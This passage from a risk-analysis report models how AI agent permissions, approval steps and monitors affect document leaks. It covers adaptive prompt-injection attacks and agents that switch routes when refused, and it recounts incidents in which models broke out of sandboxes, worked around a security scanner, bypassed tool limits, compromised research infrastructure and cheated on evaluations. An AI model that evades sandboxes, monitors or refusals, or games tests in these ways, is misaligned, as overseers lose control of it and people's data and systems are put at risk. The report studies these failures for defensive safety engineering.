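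$$\max_a L_D(a) = L_D(a^*) \leq L_C(a^*) \leq \max_a L_C(a)$$

Whatever the attackers do in D would have worked at least as well in C, where they were already doing something at least as effective.

This assumes that attackers were already using their best strategy before the company added the safeguard. If attackers in C send the usual, less effective mix out of habit, C has 2.2 expected leaks. If approval then makes their emails fail and they all discover the shell, D has 3.56. D is riskier than C if more than about 38 percent of attackers switch to the shell.

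The analysis also assumes that attackers want exactly the loss that the company is measuring. An attacker who cares about staying unnoticed might prefer mail in C, because a harmful email looks like ordinary work, and turn to the shell only when approval makes mail too difficult. The company might care about the cost of leaks as well as their number. With the costs used earlier, where one shell leak in 20 exposes a whole folder, if attackers switched entirely to the shell, the chance of a leak costing over $500,000 in 100,000 tasks would rise from 5 to about 16 percent.

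Finally, the number of attempts must not increase, and no strategy may work better in D than in C. A 4 percent increase in malicious instructions would eliminate approval's small remaining benefit. This could easily happen if the company felt safer with an approver and let the assistant read mail from more outsiders. Loosening the monitor because a person now checks the mail would make some strategies work better in D than in C.

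### Why past attacks can be a poor guide

A company might test a new safeguard by replaying last year's attacks against it. Replay has the same flaw as the fixed-rate model, because the recorded attackers can't react. If the company recorded the usual mix of attacks in C and replayed it against D, it would expect 38 percent fewer leaks, but it would get 62 percent more if all the attackers then moved to the shell.

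Attack records can even be misleading about which route is weaker. Brown and Cox give a hypothetical record of two types of attack by skilled and unskilled attackers:

| Attackers | Type 1 succeeded | Type 2 succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Unskilled | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

Type 2 works about twice as well as type 1 for both groups, and looks harder in the bottom row only because most of the people who tried it were unskilled. A defender who sees only that row would strengthen the defences against type 1 instead. If every attacker switched to type 2, the overall success rate would rise from 29 to 49 percent.

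The example is somewhat artificial. The 91 percent comes from only 11 attempts, and it's unclear why skilled attackers would choose type 1 a thousand times if type 2 worked so much better. They might have had another reason to prefer type 1, such as lower cost or greater damage, which would also affect whether they moved. Still, an operator could make the same mistake with a record of prompt injections that doesn't distinguish careful attackers from people copying text they found online.

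Companies face a similar problem when they decide which software weaknesses to patch first. Jiang, Oo and colleagues (2025), in *CyGATE*, model patching as a game in which neither side can see everything the other does. The attacker probes the network and updates its beliefs about which weaknesses remain. The defender tracks how far the attack has probably progressed and gives each weakness a score:

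$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{business value} \times \text{impact} \times \text{likelihood of exploitation}}{\text{cost of the patch}}$$

Suppose a service worth $1 million has a weakness that costs $5,000 to patch. Attackers have a 2 percent likelihood of exploiting it, which would destroy half the service's value. Its score, the expected loss divided by the cost of the patch, is 2. If the company patches a different weakness first and attackers turn to this one, the likelihood might rise to 10 percent and the score to 10. A priority list can therefore go out of date as soon as the company starts following it, unless someone recalculates the likelihoods.

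Jiang, Oo and colleagues claim that their method protects better than ranking weaknesses by CVSS severity alone. Their evidence comes from a simulation in which an attacker they designed seeks out assets with high business value. Real attackers may value different things, so a company would still need to check how much its patching order depends on what the attacker is assumed to want.

### Defences tested against adaptive attackers

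Many published tests of defences for language models also use a fixed set of attacks. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 defences against attackers who adapted to each one. In the original tests, most of the defences had attack success rates near zero. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the 12. For two defences against prompt injection, the success rate was as low as 1 percent with fixed attacks and above 95 percent with adaptive ones.

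These results don't mean that 90 percent of real attacks would succeed. Nasr and colleagues gave the attackers plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether anyone could break the defences, not how much effort it would take. They tested each defence on its own, and they caution that the rates aren't necessarily comparable between defences. The results show that a low attack success rate on a fixed test set is very weak evidence that a defence would stop a determined attacker. The same is true of the miss rates that Yang and Anthropic measured for monitors, since nobody in those tests adapted to the monitor.

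For the office assistant, adaptive attackers might raise the monitor's miss rate for their emails from 0.2 to 0.9. A's expected leaks in 100,000 tasks would then rise from 1.2 to 4.7, and B's from 0.36 to 1.41. B would still be safer than A if the approver stopped the same share of emails as before, but it would be riskier than A was at the original rates. E's address check should be less affected because rewording an email can't turn an outside address into an in-house one.

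### From one attempt to a campaign

Attackers can also try more than once. In A, each malicious instruction has a 1 percent chance of causing a leak. If the attempts are independent, the formula used earlier for an agent that retries a blocked email, $1 - (1-p)^n$, gives a 63 percent chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds. OpenAI's figures for Astra imply a lower success rate of 0.21 percent per query. At that rate, the same formula gives a 19 percent chance of at least one success in 100 attempts and an 88 percent chance in 1,000.

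The formula can give far too high a chance of success if the attempts resemble each other. A rate of 1 percent might mean that every instruction works once in 100 tries, or that one instruction in 100 always works and the rest never do. In the second case, an attacker who sends the same instruction 100 times has only a 1 percent chance of success, though success would mean 100 leaks. The expected number of leaks is the same in both cases, so a company that looks only at the average can't tell them apart. Zhou and colleagues ran each attack once per product, so they could not tell whether a failed attack would have worked on a second try.

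If attackers learn from their failures, the formula's estimate can be far too low. Suppose the first attempt has a 1 percent chance of success and each failure raises the next attempt's chance by one percentage point. The probability of success within 20 attempts is then about 90 percent, compared with 18 percent if the chance had stayed at 1 percent. The National Research Council had a similar concern about the bioterrorism model, which included a stage for repeated attacks. It recommended removing that stage, partly because the first attack would change all the model's assumptions.

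An operator can avoid choosing between these assumptions by testing whole campaigns. Testers would get a fixed number of attempts, such as 1, 10 or 100, and could change their approach after each failure. The operator would report the share of campaigns that succeeded within each limit. Each campaign counts as one trial, however many attempts it contains, so one campaign of 100 attempts provides much less evidence than 100 separate campaigns.

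The company can learn from failed attempts too. In A, the monitor catches four harmful emails for every one it misses. If the company blocked the attacker after the first catch, only one campaign in five would cause a leak, no matter how many attempts the attacker had planned. The real figure would probably be higher, because an attacker can write from a new address and the company may not recognise them. Responding to blocked attempts could still be a valuable safeguard, but a per-email miss rate wouldn't show its benefit.

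## Agents that take another route when a permission is withheld

If the application refuses a call, an agent may look for another way to finish the task, even when no attacker is steering it. A fault tree with fixed event probabilities leaves this out. The agent may also act differently when it recognises a test, in which case the test results don't represent ordinary use. Its behaviour may change again when the operator installs a new model, edits the prompt or gives the agent memory that lasts between tasks. PRA, by contrast, assumes a stable component, like a pump whose failure rate stays the same until someone replaces it.

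### When approval makes D riskier than C

In the original calculation, the agent follows 5 percent of malicious instructions by mail and 2 percent by shell, with or without an approval step. Suppose instead that approval makes mail slow or uncertain, and the agent moves a share $q$ of the instructions it would have followed by mail to the shell. D's risk per task is the sum of attacks by mail, attacks by shell and mistaken emails:

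$$P_D = 0.001 \times 0.05\,(1-q) \times 0.06 + 0.001 \times (0.02 + 0.05\,q) \times 0.5 + 0.00001 \times 0.06$$

$$P_D = 0.0000136 + 0.000022\,q$$

The 0.06 is the chance that an email gets past both the monitor and the approver. C has no approval step, so nothing moves to another route and its risk stays at 0.000022. D is riskier than C if $q$ is above 0.0000084/0.000022, or about 0.38.

| Share that moves to the shell | Expected leaks in D in 100,000 tasks | Compared with C (2.2) |
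|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.36 | 38% lower |
| 0.2 | 1.80 | 18% lower |
| 0.38 | 2.20 | Equal |
| 0.6 | 2.68 | 22% higher |
| 1 | 3.56 | 62% higher |

An attacker who already uses the best available route can't cause this reversal, because requiring approval for mail can't push them towards a better one. The agent is trying to finish its task, not to find the least guarded route. In C it sends most documents by mail because that is the ordinary way to send one, and this happens to protect the company because the monitor catches 80 percent of harmful emails. Requiring approval can lead the agent to carry out the same instructions through a route with a weaker monitor. The earlier proof that D can't be riskier than C doesn't apply, because it requires the same joint probabilities in both configurations.

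Even if every instruction moved to the shell, D would be riskier than C only if the shell monitor missed more than about 23 percent of harmful commands. A company that first reduced the monitor's miss rate below that level could add approval for mail without needing to know $q$.

The risk also depends on when the agent switches. The formula assumes that it goes straight to the shell, so the mail monitor never checks the document. If the agent tries email first and turns to the shell only after the approver refuses, approval can't make D riskier than C. The approver sees only emails that have passed the monitor, and in C each of those would have been a leak. Refusing one therefore replaces a certain leak with a 50 percent chance of one. If every refused attack led to a shell attempt, D would have 1.71 expected leaks in 100,000 tasks. The agent might also try the shell after the monitor blocks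 an email, but this could happen in both configurations. If every blocked or refused attack led to a shell attempt, C would have 4.2 expected leaks and D would have 3.71.

That protection disappears if the person reviews emails before the monitor does. The person would then refuse many emails that the monitor would have blocked anyway, and every refusal gives the agent a reason to try the shell. If the agent gives up when the monitor blocks an email but not when the person refuses one, D is riskier than C once about 48 percent of refusals lead to a shell attempt. This is a good reason to put the monitor first, which also leaves the person with fewer emails to read.

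Requiring approval is likely to push honest work to other routes too, because nearly everything the agent sends is honest work. An assistant that can't reach an approver on a Friday evening might upload a report to a client's server instead, where it could pick the wrong file or client just as it could by email. If mistaken emails moved to the shell in the same proportion as malicious ones, the break-even value of $q$ would fall from 0.38 to 0.32.

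### Agents that kept trying

The value of $q$ depends on what agents do when something blocks them, and this seems to be changing. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model built to work on its own for very long periods. Earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they reached a limit of their sandbox, the closed environment in which they run, but the new model often kept trying.

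In one evaluation, the user told the model to post its results only to Slack, but the benchmark's instructions for participants were to publish results on GitHub. The model followed the benchmark's instructions. The sandbox should have blocked access to GitHub, but the model spent an hour finding a weakness in it and then published its results. Earlier models had given up at that step. The case resembles a prompt injection without an attacker, because the model followed text it read while working instead of its user's instruction.

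On another occasion, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem it was supposed to solve. When a security scanner blocked its first attempt, it worked around the scanner and disclosed this in its comments to the user. OpenAI paused access to the model because of incidents like these.

The attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, had much greater consequences. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), several of its models got past the controls isolating them from the internet during cybersecurity evaluations in July 2026, then compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and of Hugging Face's systems. An internal research model of about the same scale as GPT-5.6 Sol was mainly responsible. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* argues that the company's production guardrails would have detected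 the incident as unsafe. That may be right, but it is the company's own judgement after the event. Because the models were operating under reduced safeguards, the incident is useful evidence of what a capable agent may attempt, but weaker evidence of how often a protected one would succeed.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases the company disclosed in October. Its Claude models exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached data that required a token or a fee, and got around limits on a tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the break-ins it disclosed earlier.

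According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, Anthropic attributes most of this behaviour to persistence, with Claude working around a restriction when it can't finish a task as given. In one case, though, Claude Haiku 4.5 was working through example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved homicide. Its instructions didn't prohibit submitting forms, so it wasn't working around a refusal, and a PRA should class the tip as an honest mistake rather than displacement.

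The limits on the fetching tool are the most relevant to the office assistant. Search Engine Journal reports that Anthropic uses them to block unwanted actions such as injection attacks. An agent that avoids such a limit to finish a legitimate task may therefore encounter malicious instructions more often. In the fault tree, displacement would then make those instructions arrive more often as well as change the route by which the agent follows them.

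These cases show that displacement happens, but they don't provide a value for $q$. An estimate would also need the occasions on which an agent met a refusal and gave up. Anthropic gives a partial denominator in its assessment of four earlier break-ins, three of which it found by scanning roughly 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have had internet access. Serious break-ins were evidently rare, but many of those runs may never have involved a refusal. The scan also missed a set of transcripts that turned out to contain the fourth break-in.

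### Measuring displacement

A company could estimate $q$ by giving the agent the same tasks, with the same planted instructions, in C and in D, and counting how often it takes each route. At the example's rates, 71 percent of the instructions that the agent follows in C go by mail. If $q$ were 0.38, the share in D would be 44 percent. The company would need about 50 followed instructions in each configuration to have an 80 percent chance of detecting this difference. Since the agent follows only 7 percent of planted instructions, the company would have to plant roughly 730 in each.

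Testing only what agents do after a refusal would take fewer resources, but it would miss the agents that avoid mail before anyone has refused them, and those are the agents that can make D riskier than C. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* lists a similar test for its model GPT-6.2, which checks whether agents bypass explicit denials.

The company also has to decide what counts as a success for the approval step. Suppose 100 harmful emails, each with one document attached, reach the approver, who refuses 70. The agent then tries to send 20 of those 70 documents by shell, and 10 get out. The approver stopped 70 percent of the emails, but the configuration stopped only 60 percent of the documents. The company has to use the second figure in the fault tree if the tree has no separate event for documents sent by shell after a refusal.

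METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, found how much such scoring decisions can matter when it measured GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallowed. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than for any other public model it had tested with the same agent software.

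| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these numbers a robust measurement. The estimates concern capability rather than harm, but a test of D would have the same problem. When METR discarded the runs in which the agent left the expected route, it lost all the data on several of the most informative long tasks. Doing the same in a test of D would remove exactly the runs that the company needs to see.

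### Refusals that end the attempt

The case for approval is much stronger if the agent usually accepts a refusal. OpenAI's account of its earlier models suggests that many did, at least when they reached the limits of a sandbox. If $q$ is close to zero, approval gives D its full 38 percent advantage over C, and even at $q = 0.2$ it prevents nearly a fifth of the leaks. If a company's agent reliably stops and asks, an experimental model's behavior in a cybersecurity test is a poor reason to leave out approval.

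Operators can also design refusals that end the attempt, since an agent that is allowed to continue after a rejected call can try something else at once. OpenAI responded to its incidents with a monitor that reads the whole sequence of actions and can pause the session until the user has looked at it. Because a paused agent can't try another route, the pause could prevent displacement between tools that have separate monitors, such as mail and the shell in D.

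OpenAI tested its new safeguards by rerunning a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more misaligned actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be of low severity. In one missed case, a resource the model had been using disappeared, and the model began exploring other machines, including some belonging to other employees, but failed to get into those. This kind of test is better than replaying recorded attacks because the agent can react to the new safeguards. The test still favours the safeguards somewhat, since OpenAI built them in response to the same incidents. OpenAI had observed no serious circumvention in the several weeks since it restored limited access, which is encouraging, but the period is short.

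Removing a permission also differs from requiring approval to use it. The approval step in D makes mail harder to use but leaves the shell open. B has no shell, so an agent that avoids mail would need a route the company never intended to provide. Even if every instruction the agent would have followed by mail moved to such a route, and the route was unmonitored, B would be riskier than A only if the route worked more than about 23 percent of the time. That should be unlikely for an assistant with a few narrow tools.

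E is a harder case because its address check refuses every harmful email to an outsider, so the agent there meets the most refusals and has the most reason to look for another route. E remains safer than B as long as fewer than 6 percent of the refused emails end in a leak by another route. The agent needs no technical skill to find one, because it can email the contract to a colleague and ask them to forward it. The check allows this, and staff who are used to the assistant's requests may well agree. A rule that confidential attachments can go only to people already working on the file would mostly close this route.

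An operator may also wrongly believe it has removed an agent's access. The model that published on GitHub had no permitted way to reach the site, so an analyst building a fault tree would probably have set "the agent can reach GitHub" to false. For an agent that will search for an hour, the analyst should treat this as a basic event whose probability is the chance that the sandbox has a weakness and the agent finds it. That probability grows with the agent's time and number of attempts, so a time limit on ordinary tasks would reduce it.

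After discovering the actions it disclosed in October, Anthropic removed live internet access from all its internal evaluations, extending an existing cutoff, as Search Engine Journal reports. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*, describes the change more cautiously as a restriction on some types of internet access during testing. A developer can do this because its evaluations can often use simulated websites. The company with the office assistant can't remove outside mail as easily if its staff write to clients all day.

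### Tests that the agent recognises

A model may notice that it is being tested, for example because the documents look invented or an obstacle seems too convenient. The usual worry is that it will then behave well and the test will underestimate the risk, as may have happened with the newer version of Mythos in the supply-chain test described earlier. But a model that notices the test can also lead it to overestimate the risk.

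Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models behaved in safety tests and in real use. They studied long tasks in which the agent meets a warning, restriction or other obstacle and has to decide how to respond, and they looked for comparable decisions in production. All six models did worse in the tests, and the gaps were largest for the models that most often stated a wrong idea of what the test was for.

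The researchers then varied what they told the agents. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but its success rate rose substantially when it was told the evaluation's correct objective and fell substantially when it was told a wrong one. One plausible explanation is that an agent that thinks the test is a puzzle treats the restriction as part of the puzzle.

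The experiment is good evidence that a model's beliefs about a test affect its behaviour in it, but weaker evidence that those beliefs explain the gap between test and production behaviour, because Hsu and Arnesen found only an association between the beliefs and the gap. The size of the gap also depends on how closely the production decisions match the test decisions, and real users rarely create the exact situation a tester had in mind. Hsu and Arnesen published the work through OpenAI, which has an interest in showing that its products behave better in use than in tests, but also has production data that few outsiders could obtain.

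For the office assistant, a test error in either direction could change the decision. Suppose the agent moves half of its instructions to the shell in tests but only 30 percent in real use. Based on the tests, D would have 2.46 expected leaks in 100,000 tasks and look riskier than C, although the real figure is 2.02 and approval would reduce the risk. If the agent instead moved 30 percent in tests and half in real use, the company would adopt an approval step that increased its risk.

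Tests with this error can still be useful for comparing models, since OpenAI reports that models that scored better in the tests also tended to do better in production. This doesn't show that the tests can be used to compare permissions. OpenAI also warns that models are getting better at spotting obstacles that seem designed to test them, and an approval step is an obstacle. An agent in D might therefore recognise a test more often than the same agent in C, and the error would then differ between the two configurations.

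Making tests more realistic helps, but only for a while. OpenAI notes that an environment that fooled one generation of models may look artificial to the next. A company that already runs the assistant can check its tests against real refusals. Approvers will sometimes reject ordinary emails because of a wrong attachment or a clumsy sentence, and the company can see in the log what the agent did next. If the agent tried another route after 10 of 100 refusals, the 95 percent interval for that rate would be about 5 to 18 percent. The rate comes from honest work, so it isn't the same as $q$, but a much higher rate in the company's tests would suggest that the tests are misleading.

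### New models, prompts and memories

A company may measure $q$ correctly and then change the agent. Suppose it tests D with a model that moves only 5 percent of its instructions to the shell. D has 1.47 expected leaks in 100,000 tasks, a third fewer than C. The company then upgrades to a more persistent model that moves 60 percent. D's expected leaks rise to 2.68, although no tool, right or safeguard has changed, and the approval step now increases expected leaks instead of reducing them. The two percentages are invented, but the contrast between OpenAI's long-running model and its predecessors makes a jump of this kind plausible.

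The company shouldn't pool test results from the two models. If the old one completed 300 test tasks without a failure and the new one has completed 20, pooling them would give an upper limit of about 0.9 percent, but the new model's 20 tasks alone give a limit of 14 percent. Using the old results as a prior is reasonable if the analyst gives them little weight, but even a small weight is hard to justify for $q$, since a more capable model may find routes that the old one couldn't.

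Behaviour can also change well before anyone acts on it. The behaviour that led to the Hugging Face attack had emerged in OpenAI's research environment more than two months earlier, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*. Claude submitted the false police tip on 18 July, and Anthropic did not discover it until 28 September. If an operator detects incidents this late, its incident record may describe a model that it no longer uses.

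METR believes that the prompts in its agent software and the exact wording of tasks can influence how often a model cheats. A prompt can also lose its effect during a single task. OpenAI found that its models became worse at retaining instructions over long runs, and had to train its long-running model specifically to retain them. An instruction such as "ask before you send files" may therefore work in a test of ten steps and fail after several hundred.

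Memory between tasks creates a slower kind of drift. Suppose each refusal has a 1 percent chance of leading the agent to discover that it can send files through the shell when mail is held up. If it saves this discovery in a memory that it reads before every task, and always uses the shell from then on, $q$ jumps from 0 to 1. The chance that this has happened after $n$ refusals is $1 - 0.99^n$, which reaches 38 percent after 48 refusals. A test with an empty memory would not reveal this drift. If several agents share one memory, they also share the discovery, and a company that runs 20 assistants could get through 48 refusals in a day. Clearing the memory between tasks would keep the agent closer to the one the company tested, but it would also delete useful things the agent had learned about its work.

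## Ranking without fixed failure rates

A fault tree needs a rate for each route the agent might take, and those rates can change with the permissions, the model or the agent's memory. An analyst can avoid this problem by not predicting the agent's choices. The simplest way is to assume that the agent will do anything its permissions allow, and then work out which losses are still possible. This loses detail, because a route the agent uses every day counts the same as one it will probably never use.

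### What the permissions make reachable

This approach is called reachability analysis. The analyst lists the facts that matter to the loss, such as "the agent has read a confidential document" and "an outsider has the document". They start with the facts that are true when a task begins, add every fact that a permitted action could make true, and repeat until nothing new appears. In A to D, the agent is allowed to read a document and to mail an outsider, so a leak is reachable in two actions. In E, the agent can get the document to any colleague but not to an outsider, as long as the address check works and nobody forwards the document.

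The procedure always ends because the list of facts is finite. It also doesn't require the analyst to predict the agent's behaviour, which Shi and colleagues proved is impossible for an arbitrary agent. *Agents as Software* (2026) gives the example of an agent with a refund tool. Even if a refund request contains a valid order number and amount, the agent shouldn't be able to issue the refund until the workflow has established that the order exists, the customer has returned the goods and the amount is allowed. The analyst looks for any path that reaches the tool before these conditions are established.

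*Reachability, Not Observation* (Takashita, 2026) compared this kind of check with a list of forbidden strings on a trading application. The reachability check found all eight planted holes, and the list found two. Takashita wrote the application and planted the holes, so the perfect score may not carry over to other software. A separate inventory of one coding agent's tools is more relevant to permissions. After every tool named for a particular effect was removed, the agent could still produce five of ten effects through its shell. Removing the mail tool from C would have the same weakness, because a program run from the shell can also send mail.

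### Counting safeguards on the weakest route

Reachability separates E from the other four configurations but doesn't rank those four. To rank them, the analyst can count the safeguards on each route to the loss and score each configuration by its lowest count. A safeguard counts only if the agent can't influence whether it operates, which excludes instructions in the prompt and any monitor the agent could switch off.

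| Configuration | Routes to an outsider | Safeguards on the least guarded route | Highest chance that one harmful attempt succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | None | No route | 0 |
| B | Mail | 2 | 0.06 |
| A | Mail | 1 | 0.2 |
| C | Mail, shell | 1 | 0.5 |
| D | Mail, shell | 1 | 0.5 |

The count ranks E safest, then B, with A, C and D tied for last. The fault tree gives a finer order, with D between B and C, but that order can fail if approval pushes the agent from mail to the shell. D becomes riskier than C once more than about 38 percent of the mail instructions move to the shell. The count stays the same because it is already based on the agent using the least guarded route.

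Safety engineers have long used a similar rule. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of aircraft designers, who must show that an aircraft can still climb if an engine fails at the worst moment of take-off, however unlikely that failure is. Unlike A, C and D, B meets a comparable standard, because no single safeguard failure causes a leak.

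E's position depends on treating its address check as a permission that removes the route. If the analyst instead treats the check as a safeguard that might fail, E has only one safeguard and ties with A. The fault tree, however, ranks E as safer than B as long as the check stops more than 94 percent of harmful emails. In the safeguard count, a monitor that misses a fifth of harmful calls counts the same as one that misses half. If the monitor ran on the same computer as the shell, the agent might be able to turn it off, which would leave C and D with no safeguards.

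### Worst cases with probabilities

The last column of the table is a compromise. It uses the miss rates of the safeguards but no rates for the agent, which always takes the weakest route. Baheri and Wei (2026), in *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability*, extend this idea to tasks with many steps. An engineer describes the agent's situation by a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether it is inside a protected directory. A filter then lists the tool calls allowed in each situation, always including one that stops the task and hands control to a person. The highest probability of reaching the loss within $k$ more calls is

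$$V_k(s) = \max_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\,V_{k-1}(s')$$

Here $s$ is the current situation, $a$ is an allowed call and $s'$ is the situation that follows. $V$ is 1 once the loss has happened and 0 once the agent has stopped. Because the formula takes the maximum over all allowed calls, the result holds for any model behind the filter. An operator can therefore replace the model without repeating the calculation.

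The worst case quickly becomes very pessimistic when an agent can retry. If an agent set on leaking a document can make ten attempts, and the safeguards' misses are independent, the probability that it succeeds at least once is 46 percent in B, 89 percent in A and 99.9 percent in C and D. Ending the session after the first blocked attempt would return these probabilities to those in the table.

Baheri and Wei estimate the probabilities $P$ from logs and then use the worst values consistent with those logs, which takes a lot of data. Suppose there are 20 combinations of situation and call, each with two possible results, and the company has 1,000 logged examples of each combination. Even if one combination never led to harm in the logs, their formula at 95 percent confidence puts its harm probability as high as about 5.8 percent. Lowering this to 0.1 percent would take about 3.3 million examples.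 Calls with only one possible result, such as a deletion that the database always blocks, need no data.

The reported tests produced no unsafe outcomes in 1,050 episodes with seven agents, six of them built on openly available language models. By the formula for clean tests, the average rate of unsafe outcomes in those tests is below about 0.3 percent. The guarantee holds only if a call has the same effect whichever agent makes it. This assumption is reasonable for a file system, but a monitor that is a language model may miss more emails from an agent that writes more persuasively. The 0.2 and 0.06 in the table could therefore change with the agent's model, but the count of safeguards would not.

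### One tool call through STPA

Reachability and counting both cover only the routes the analyst has listed. Analysts can find more routes with system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), a method from MIT. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) describes its steps. The analyst defines the losses and hazards, draws a diagram of who controls what and with what feedback, and lists the control actions that could be unsafe. They then work out how each unsafe action might happen and turn the results into requirements.

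*From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) provides a checklist that helps with the list of unsafe actions. It covers actions that are absent, incorrect, mistimed, in the wrong order, prolonged or stopped early. Applying it to the office assistant's tool for sending mail might give the following results, which omit stopping early because it wouldn't cause a leak here.

| Problem | Unsafe control action | Constraint |
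|---|---|---|
| Absent | The agent sends no warning to a document's owner after mailing it to the wrong client | The mail server reports every outgoing attachment to the owner |
| Incorrect | The agent mails a confidential document to an outsider | Confidential attachments go only to people listed on the file |
| Mistimed | The agent mails a contract before the company has agreed to release it | The server holds the contract until its release date |
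| Wrong order | The agent adds an attachment after a person has approved the email | Approval lapses if the recipient, text or attachments change |
| Prolonged | Automatic forwarding to a consultant continues after a project ends | Forwarding stops on the project's end date |

The fault tree omits the wrong-order case. It includes approval only as a step that fails 30 percent of the time, but in this case the approver makes no mistake, because the email they saw was harmless. Unless the company enforces the constraint, B, like A, has only one effective safeguard against this kind of leak.

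*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) adapts STPA to a calendar agent that can list events, change them and send email. In its example, a user's appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease clashes with a work meeting. With no attacker involved, the agent moves the meeting and mentions the appointment in its email to colleagues. Doshi and colleagues derived two requirements from what users and other attendees value: emails must leave out private details, and attendees must hear about every change. They turned these into rules that software outside the agent can enforce on each tool call. The rules block some data flows, require others, allow safe ones automatically and leave the rest for the user to decide.

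They then checked a formal model of the system with Alloy, a program that searches every sequence of steps up to a fixed length. Alloy quickly found leaks in the model without the rules. After the rules were added, it found none, and the agent could still reschedule an event and notify the participants. The check covered only the design, because the enforcement software had not yet been built. The result also depends on correct labels, since the rule won't block anything if nobody marks the appointment as private. The strictest rule they mention, blocking all email after the agent has listed events, would probably make the agent useless, because it has to list events to find a clash.

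Other recent work applies STPA to subjects less directly related to an agent's individual tools. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) applies it to advanced AI systems, and derives constraints by inverting each hazard and adding a response in case the hazard still occurs. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies it to AI-assisted safety tools. One hazard it found is emailing a report while validation errors are unresolved, which any agent with an email tool could do.

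STPA is labour-intensive. A small system with five components and 20 control actions can produce 80 unsafe control actions and 320 loss scenarios, according to *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*. STPA can't rank configurations by itself because it produces no probabilities. Its best use here is probably to find events and routes to include in the fault tree or the safeguard count.

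### Markov models from logged runs

An operator with plenty of logs can estimate the agent's overall behaviour instead of assuming the worst. A Markov model describes a run as a series of states, with a probability of moving from each state to the next. The analyst can use these probabilities to calculate the chance of ever reaching an unsafe state. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) calls this probabilistic model checking and gives "authenticated" and "budget exceeded" as examples of facts that might define a state.

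In *ProbGuard*, Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2025) built such a model for a simulated household robot run by GPT-4o-mini. They recorded 30 runs of each task and reduced every step to a state defined by a few facts, such as whether the stove was on and whether the robot was in the kitchen. They then counted the moves between states. In one example, the robot went from "stove off" to "stove on" in 31 of 184 cases, or 17 percent. During a new run, a monitor looks up the probability of staying safe from the current state and intervenes if that probability is below a chosen threshold.

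Thirty runs may not show every possible move, so Wang and colleagues add one imaginary observation to each move that isn't ruled out. If a state had 184 recorded moves and three possible successors, a successor that had never occurred would get a probability of 1/187, or about 0.5 percent. This is sensible for a robot that was unsafe in 41 percent of its runs, but for an office assistant that mails the wrong document once in 100,000 tasks, the imaginary observation would push the estimate far above the real rate.

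The model also assumes that the next state depends only on the current one, which may be false if the facts chosen to describe the state leave out something important. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) recommends testing whether such a model fits the logs and reporting the uncertainty from a limited number of runs. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that 30 runs are too few for a formal guarantee. Under their method, estimating the household robot's risk to within ten percentage points would take between 530 and about 100,000 runs.

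For ranking permissions, the main problem is that the model combines the agent's choices with their effects:

$$P(s' \mid s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,P(s' \mid s, a)$$

Here $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the agent chooses action $a$ in state $s$. In C, the agent follows five malicious instructions by mail for every two by shell, so a Markov model fitted to C's logs would give a 29 percent chance that a followed instruction causes a leak. Adding D's approval step while keeping the same choices gives 19 percent. If the agent switched entirely to the shell, the true figure would be 50 percent, but the company could not learn this from C's logs. The estimates hold only for the logged configuration, so the company would need new logs for each alternative. Baheri and Wei avoid the problem by assuming that the agent always makes the worst permitted choice.

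### What tight limits cost

Wang and colleagues also measured how many tasks the robot completed at different thresholds, where a higher threshold makes the monitor stricter. The last column shows unsafe runs divided by completed tasks.

| Monitor | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks | Unsafe runs per 100 completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.6% | 59.4% | 68 |
| Stops the robot, threshold 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% | 60 |
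| Stops the robot, threshold 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% | 52 |
| Stops the robot, threshold 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% | 26 |
| Stops the robot, threshold 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% | 25 |
| Warns the robot, threshold 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% | 29 |

The strictest setting cut unsafe runs by 94 percent, but much of that came from the robot doing less. The reduction per completed task was 64 percent. Warning the robot and letting it revise its plan gave nearly the same rate of unsafe runs per completed task and kept four fifths of the completions.

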